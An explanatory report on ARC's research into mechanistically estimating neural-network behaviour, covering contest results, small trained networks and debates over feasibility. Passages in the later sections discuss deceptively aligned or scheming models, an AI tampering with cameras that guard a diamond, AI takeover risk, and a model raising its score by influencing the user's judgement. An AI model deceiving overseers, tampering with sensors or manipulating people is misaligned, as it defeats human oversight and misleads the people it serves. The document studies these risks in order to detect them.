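Most public information about the methods in Phase 1 comes from the participants. *A technique census of Phase 1*, posted on the contest's forum on 13 August 2026, compares the write-ups that had appeared by then. The participant jamesrahenry (2026) published an update, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, five days later. Language models helped summarize the write-ups for both documents, and many entrants also used them to develop their programs. The figures are unofficial scores on 50 public networks.

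By these accounts, cumulant methods lost to sampling. Methods that track means and covariances could not score below about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ at any budget, while plain sampling reached about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. Higher orders helped much less in deep networks than in shallow ones. One participant measured a 46-fold gain from K = 3 at 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32 layers, where the result was also unstable. With K = 4, the program ran out of memory.

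The most successful published entries used *cubature*, which runs the network on a fixed, balanced set of inputs instead of random ones. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output, so a program can account for the length of the input exactly and needs to average only over directions. Several teams chose the same set of 66,048 directions. One of them, skye_nygaard (2026), reported a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about 4.2 times better than the sampling reference.

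| Published entry or reference | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁷) | Score after compute discount (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, full budget | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Improved cumulant method (Team Puffi) | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Cubature (skye_nygaard) | 2.4 | 1.55 |
| Cubature with a cumulant correction (Team Puffi) | 1.9 | 0.91 |

Cubature does not have to be random, but it still generalizes from the inputs it ran to all the others, so it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense. Its success therefore counts against ARC's expectation as much as the success of random sampling would.

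Deduction did contribute to some of the best published entries. Team Puffi used a cumulant method to estimate the average activations in layer 9, where such methods are still fairly accurate, and compared these estimates with the averages over its cubature inputs. The gap indicated how unrepresentative those inputs were for that network. Correcting the final estimate for this gap reduced the error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%). So a partly mechanistic method can improve on one that only runs the network, even at this depth.

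The same team also found a better cumulant method. It rebuilds an approximation to the fourth cumulants in every layer from a few patterns in the covariances, instead of tracking them all. On the team's test networks, its error at layer 32 was 77% lower than that of K = 3 and 48% lower than that of K = 4, and it used about 1/200th of the computation of K = 4. Its error was still about eight times that of cubature on the same networks.

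Some of these measurements support Wu and colleagues' account of why depth is a problem. Team Puffi found that the error grew roughly as a power of depth, with an exponent of 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4. The conjectured formula predicts exponents of 3 and 4.

jamesrahenry measured where the balance tips, by comparing a simple analytic method with plain sampling at equal cost for several widths and depths. At 12 layers the analytic method won at every width. The depth at which sampling caught up rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were about level, with a ratio of 1.04 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38.

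Sampling won the contest by a wider margin than this because the contest allowed about 65,000 samples. jamesrahenry used only twice as many samples as the network's width, or 512 at width 256, which matched the small amount of compute the analytic method used. More samples always reduce the error of sampling, but a cumulant method with a fixed K cannot use extra compute. Even when another participant gave a method of this type the true means and covariances at every layer, the error of the final estimate was 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, slightly worse than plain sampling with the full budget.

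This is consistent with the theorems, which apply to networks of fixed depth as the width grows. The Phase 1 networks were only eight times as wide as they were deep, and Wu and colleagues had already reported problems at a quarter of that depth.

Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes, allowed every method and attracted well over a thousand graded submissions, yet the published mechanistic entries finished behind those that ran the network. This is at least moderate evidence that deduction in deep random networks is harder than ARC expected, although ARC's forecast concerned the best possible algorithm, which a contest lasting a few weeks cannot identify. The result is weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, which allows the estimator to be slower than sampling by any constant factor. A comparison at one network size cannot show whether the gap is larger than that.

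### Unpublished leaders and missing results

The published methods may not be representative. The census cites a participant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than the participant's own, and that nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. Prizes for the best score give a leading team a reason to keep its method secret until the contest ends.

The two highest-ranked entries in Phase 1 had errors far below what published techniques could explain. AIcrowd removed both when it recalculated the public scores. The new leading entry, whose method is also unpublished, has a mean squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times lower than plain sampling and 5 times lower than the best cubature entries. jamesrahenry thinks its compute use resembles that of a cubature method, but nobody outside the team can say whether it avoids sampling. If it does, ARC's forecast would seem much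 more plausible.

Public scores can also mislead. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant described an entry that used varying amounts of compute on the public networks but the same amount on every private one, which suggests that it recognized the public ones. Another participant reported a bug in the FLOP counter that roughly doubled the compute available to a program.

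Official statements confirm the general picture but not the details. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, and that evaluation on private networks was still in progress. AIcrowd had not announced the results of that evaluation by early October 2026.

ARC will award separate prizes for the best algorithmic contribution. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling. A mechanistic entry could therefore win one of these prizes without having the lowest error, so the prizes will not show which kind of method is most accurate.

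Phase 2, which closes on 17 October, should be a fairer comparison in one respect, because it forbids computation that the counter does not measure. The organizers also made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. The ratio of depth to width falls from 1/8 to 1/64, which under the conjectured formula would divide the error of a K = 3 method by 512. Entrants still have to find a version of that method that uses less compute, since the original would need about four times the compute allowed. If sampling wins again, it will have won under conditions chosen to favour cumulant methods. A win for cumulant methods would support the claim about width, but would not show whether deduction can match sampling in networks as deep, relative to their width, as those of Phase 1.

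## The step from random to trained networks

Wu and colleagues proved their theorems for networks at initialization, before any training. Cumulant propagation works there because high-order cumulants are small and random weights make most of their contributions cancel. A thousand contributions of size 0.01 add up to only about 0.3 if their signs are random. If training changes the weights so that all the signs agree, the same contributions add up to 10.

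The method can then fail badly. Suppose a network has a wide hidden layer of tanh units and one output unit that applies a ReLU. With suitable output weights, the sum entering the output unit can closely approximate z₁z₂z₃, the product of three independent standard normal inputs. This product has mean 0 and variance 1, so covariance propagation estimates the network's average output as 0.40, which is 57% above the true average of 0.25. The product's fourth cumulant is 24, so the correction factor that helped in the network with two hidden units, 1 − κ₄/24σ⁴, is 0. Tracking the fourth cumulant therefore changes the estimate to 0, which is further from the true average.

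### Wide networks with one trained layer

*Competing with sampling* describes the Alignment Research Center's first serious work on trained weights. The network has a very wide hidden layer with random weights, and gradient descent trains only the weights from that layer to the output. The estimator has to match sampling for every possible setting of the trained weights, on average over the random ones. A separate program has to produce advice for the estimator from a record of training, in time proportional to the length of that record.

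ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Its researchers instead approximate the sum entering the output unit by a polynomial in the inputs. They store the coefficients in tables, one for each degree, and calculate the cumulants of the sum from those tables. For a quadratic polynomial in standard normal inputs,

f = Σ A_ij (z_i z_j − δ_ij), where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise,

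the third cumulant is 8 Σ A_ij A_jk A_ki, with A symmetric. Each term multiplies three entries of the same table, linked in a ring by their indices. With higher degrees there are many more ways to link the entries, and each cumulant becomes an infinite sum over all of them.

The tables serve as the advice π, which may be about as long as the list of trained weights, with one weight per hidden unit. With 100 inputs and a million hidden units, a full table for the third-degree terms has 100³, or one million, entries, about as many as there are weights. ARC finds that all the tables the estimator needs fit within this limit if the number of samples it must match is smaller than the number of hidden units.

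ARC also believes that a program can learn the tables in parallel with gradient descent. This is plausible because each entry is a weighted sum of the trained weights, so when a training step makes a small change to the weights, the entries change in proportion.

Computing the infinite sum is harder. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC was still looking for faster ways to calculate the terms and identify the negligible ones. It reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution, and warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. The setting is also narrow, because in most networks training changes every layer and the hidden layers are not vastly wider than the input.

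### Recording structure as it forms

ARC hopes to do something similar for entire networks. In his overview for ARC, Winer describes a program that monitors training and converts the structure it detects into advice for a mechanistic estimator. He thinks monitoring is necessary because analyzing the finished weights alone would fail if someone had obfuscated them.

The monitoring program would have to run from the start of training. Matolcsi imagines a company that no longer trains models from scratch and only adjusts one it built years earlier. Nobody would have recorded how the structure in the old model formed. As he understands it, this could be fatal to the plan, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model.

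Language models create another difficulty because their training begins with predicting the next token in a huge amount of text. ARC's research program would have to explain why the model predicts text well, long before anyone knows which later behaviour will matter for safety. ARC answers that the explanation should be as adaptable as the model. If a little further training can turn a text predictor into a coding assistant, a little further work should turn an explanation of the predictor into an explanation of the assistant. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory but finds it daunting.

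### Advice as compression

ARC does not yet know what form the advice should take in general. Winer's best guess is that it should be a type of compression, based on two ideas from the theory of computation.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. A typical random string of a million bits has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

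Any rare property that is easy to describe lowers a network's Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose only one in 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the weights has such a property. One can then specify a network that has it by giving its position in a list of all such networks, which takes about 100 fewer bits than writing out the weights.

A random string has the highest Kolmogorov complexity but no structure. *Sophistication* is meant to measure only the structure in a string. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the string, where the set must be small enough that the bits needed to pick out the string look random. For example, a million-bit string made of 500,000 random bits, each written twice in a row, has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 500,000 but low sophistication. A short program can specify the set of all million-bit strings with doubled bits, and the string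 is a random member of that set.

A network could have the same kind of structure. If every unit in a layer has an exact copy, an estimator designed for independent weights will give wrong estimates because it does not account for the correlation between copies. Once the advice specifies the copying, the estimator can treat the remaining weights as random. Winer describes this as turning a worst case into an average one, since weights that are very unusual for one distribution become typical of another.

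The amount of computation matters as well as the length of the description. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all of its weights. In principle, that program contains everything there is to know about AlphaZero. But running it means repeating all of the training, so it doesn't help someone who wants a quick estimate of how often the network loses.

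Winer suggests that good advice might therefore be a series of programs, starting with a short one that takes very long to run, with each later program longer but faster than the one before. He also notes that this idea resembles the plan to monitor training, because a record of training describes a process that produces the network. He says he doesn't fully understand the connection and calls many of his thoughts on the subject half-baked. No one has yet shown how an estimator would use such a series to improve an estimate for a real network.

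### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC has also tried to explain very small trained networks by hand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of them as test cases for complete understanding. They are recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, in four families that each perform a different algorithmic task. Because the tasks and input distributions are specified exactly, a complete explanation is possible in principle.

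ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These recurrent networks read the list one number at a time. After reading the number x_t, the network updates its hidden units h:

h_{t+1} = ReLU( W^hh h_t + W^hi x_t ), starting from h₀ = 0.

At the end, a third matrix turns the hidden units into one score per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers. ARC's *AlgZoo* analyzes three networks in detail, and ARC can explain some of them much better than others.

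| Parameters | Hidden units | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Complete, and far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling, and more or less complete |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no estimate that competes with sampling |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis led it to a version of the smallest network that is always right:

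- h₁ = ( ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀) );
- after the second number, one hidden unit holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁);
- the score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse.

For the list 3, 1, the hidden units end at 0 and 2, and the scores are −2 and 2. The network correctly chooses the second position.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with coefficients that change between six regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, perfect accuracy only requires one coefficient to be larger than the other. In the remaining two, it requires the coefficients to be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. This mismatch causes errors only in a thin wedge next to the line x₀ = x₁, which covers about one in 13,000 inputs,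 very close to the measured error rate. ARC reached this estimate with a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC also applied surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how surprising it is that each part of an explanation works out. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights contributes 14 bits, checking which coefficient is larger in four regions contributes 4, and the two close matches contribute about 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly equals the amount of optimization that training put into the network, so ARC considers this explanation complete.

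Checking every region doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for hidden units with a recognizable role. One unit approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Others leave out a different position and store the largest remaining number minus the most recent one.

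These quantities are useful for the task. In the list 5, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out the 5 or the 7 does not change it. ARC built by hand a network with 22 hidden units that calculates all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time. But ARC could identify the roles of only 5 of the trained network's 16 units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and treating small weights as zero causes larger errors as the analysis moves to more complicated units. Volunteers have since described more of the circuit, partly by observing its activations, but ARC's standard requires deducing such patterns from the weights.

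ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched sampling on this network. It has challenged other researchers to find such an estimate, and suggests testing their methods on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, so that a method can't succeed by luck on one example.

Cumulant propagation beats sampling on random MLPs with nearly 200,000 weights, but no known method matches sampling on a trained recurrent network with only 432. Training may not be the only reason, since ARC expects recurrent networks to be harder than MLPs even when their weights are random. Language models can easily perform the same task as this small network, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should be able to explain the small network first. ARC describes explaining networks by hand as a warm-up for methods that would find explanations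 automatically.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Networks trained on real data raise a problem that ARC's algorithmic tasks avoid. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The explanation lies in American political history, not in the weights, so within the network it is a brute fact that one word usually follows the other. Matolcsi calls such facts *empirical regularities* and considers them the point where ARC's project is most likely to fail.

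An explanation has to leave some of these regularities unexplained. But it must not also leave unexplained why the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, because deceptive alignment could be the real reason. Matolcsi sees no clear way to decide which regularities can be left unexplained.

Looking for deeper explanations everywhere would not work either. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm that searches for the best explanation of the model's behaviour might end up working towards Newton's theory, which the model never used. The search could take far more computation than training did and still not find the facts that matter for safety.

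Matolcsi sees a similar problem with explanations that refer to goals. People who know nothing about a shop's deliveries still expect to find food there, because the staff are competent and their job is to stack the shelves. Explaining an AI's success in a world full of people and other machines will require this kind of reasoning. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains guarding the diamond and tampering with the cameras equally well.

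He also doubts that explanations always exist, even in pure mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple heuristic argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

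### Replies to Matolcsi

One early reply was that gradient descent already solves a version of the problem. Training a language model finds a workable compromise between memorizing facts, such as "Obama", and deriving them from something more general, as with falling fruit, without anyone specifying which to do. A well-chosen loss for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find a model that performs well, and it may find a scheming one. The search for explanations would have to reveal the scheming, even though this doesn't help predict the model's performance, and ignore countless other details that don't help either.

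ARC had previously expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. By 2026, it aimed to explain everything in a purely computational system. For a chess network with a known opponent, an estimator should be able to deduce how much losing the queen lowers the chance of winning, and its answer should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out games.

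Under the new plan, an explanation also would not need to include unimportant details, because the estimator could work them out when a question required them, within the computation allowed for that question. Only facts about data from an unknown source would be left unexplained, and the program would look for the simplest ones that suffice. This search could accept a simple fact such as "Obama follows Barack", but it should not choose "This model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

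Under this answer, ARC can no longer blame an empirical regularity if it can't explain a network that plays chess or finds the second-largest number. The reply concedes that the change makes the agenda more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps, where the network with 432 parameters remains unexplained. It also concedes that a program would still have to choose which facts about the data to learn.

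The ARC researcher who saw anomaly detection mainly as a test case argued that a framework for heuristic arguments that applies convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something even if the full plan failed, just as a complete human understanding of networks would be. Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting but argued that it would have to deal with empirical regularities. After discussing this with colleagues, the researcher accepted that any realistic safety application would have to deal with them, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

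Matolcsi says he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several networks performing different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases. Even without such a method, he sees a decent chance that ARC's research will produce a useful practical technique along the way.

### The odds each side gives

Matolcsi puts the probability that ARC's ambitious agenda will work at about 0%. He knows this may sound overconfident, but he reasons that if he raised the figure just to be cautious, he would have to keep working on something he did not believe in, because of the stakes. He reports that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance.

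Christiano's estimate from August 2026 is at the low end of that range. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He defines success by three conditions:

- a program can find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently;
- the method also works for models trained on real-world data;
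- the explanations lead to accurate estimates, including answers to questions that sampling could not settle.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because Matolcsi gave his in 2025, before ARC revised its plan. Both men still consider failure much more likely than success. They disagree about whether the chance of success is large enough to justify the work.

Christiano thinks it is, partly because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods for keeping AI under control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller ways it might help, could lower the risk of an AI takeover, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. When he wrote, the gap was still very wide. He observed that the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI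 language model, solves a certain type of mathematics problem is to run it and count.

### Inputs known only from samples

Even a complete explanation of a network would not be enough to predict its behavior in use, which also depends on its inputs. The matching sampling principle assumes that the distribution of inputs is fully specified, but for a chatbot, engineers have only examples from a distribution that nobody can write down. As Winer points out in his overview for ARC, deduction cannot establish how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice.

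His solution is to learn about the inputs from samples but analyze the model mechanistically. Suppose the inputs to a single ReLU come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0. Averaging the ReLU's output over T samples gives a mean squared error of about 0.34/T. Another method is to estimate the mean from the samples, then calculate the ReLU's average output for a normal distribution with that mean. The mean squared error is then about 0.25/T for large T, so the same data gives a more accurate answer.

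The improvement depends on knowing that the inputs are normally distributed, but real text has no such simple form. Winer suggests that researchers might instead assume a more flexible family of distributions, such as the outputs of a generative network with unknown parameters. He reports that ARC previously had no approach to this problem and now sees a series of well-defined technical questions.

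Winer justifies sampling the inputs but not the model on the grounds that gradient descent has strongly optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the outside world in this way. The argument is weakest for inputs designed to mislead the model, such as prompts written to defeat its safeguards.

### A precise target

ARC's plan also requires engineers to define what they want the model to do, using a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The function may be far too slow to use in practice, but it has to be well defined. Winer doubts that any short list of rules could capture morality.

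He describes two ways to avoid writing such a list. *Corrigibility* here means leaving hard questions to the user's future self. *Indirect normativity* means relying on the model's best guess about what an idealized version of that future self would want. Winer favours a modest combination, in which the AI keeps the user safe, helps them learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves any question they can't yet answer to their future self.

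If the user's later judgement determines the score, a model can raise its score either by improving the world or by influencing that judgement. A suitable function would have to reward only the improvement. Winer suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model towards either kind of target, but he says that nobody at ARC has worked out how and that tests are years away. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.
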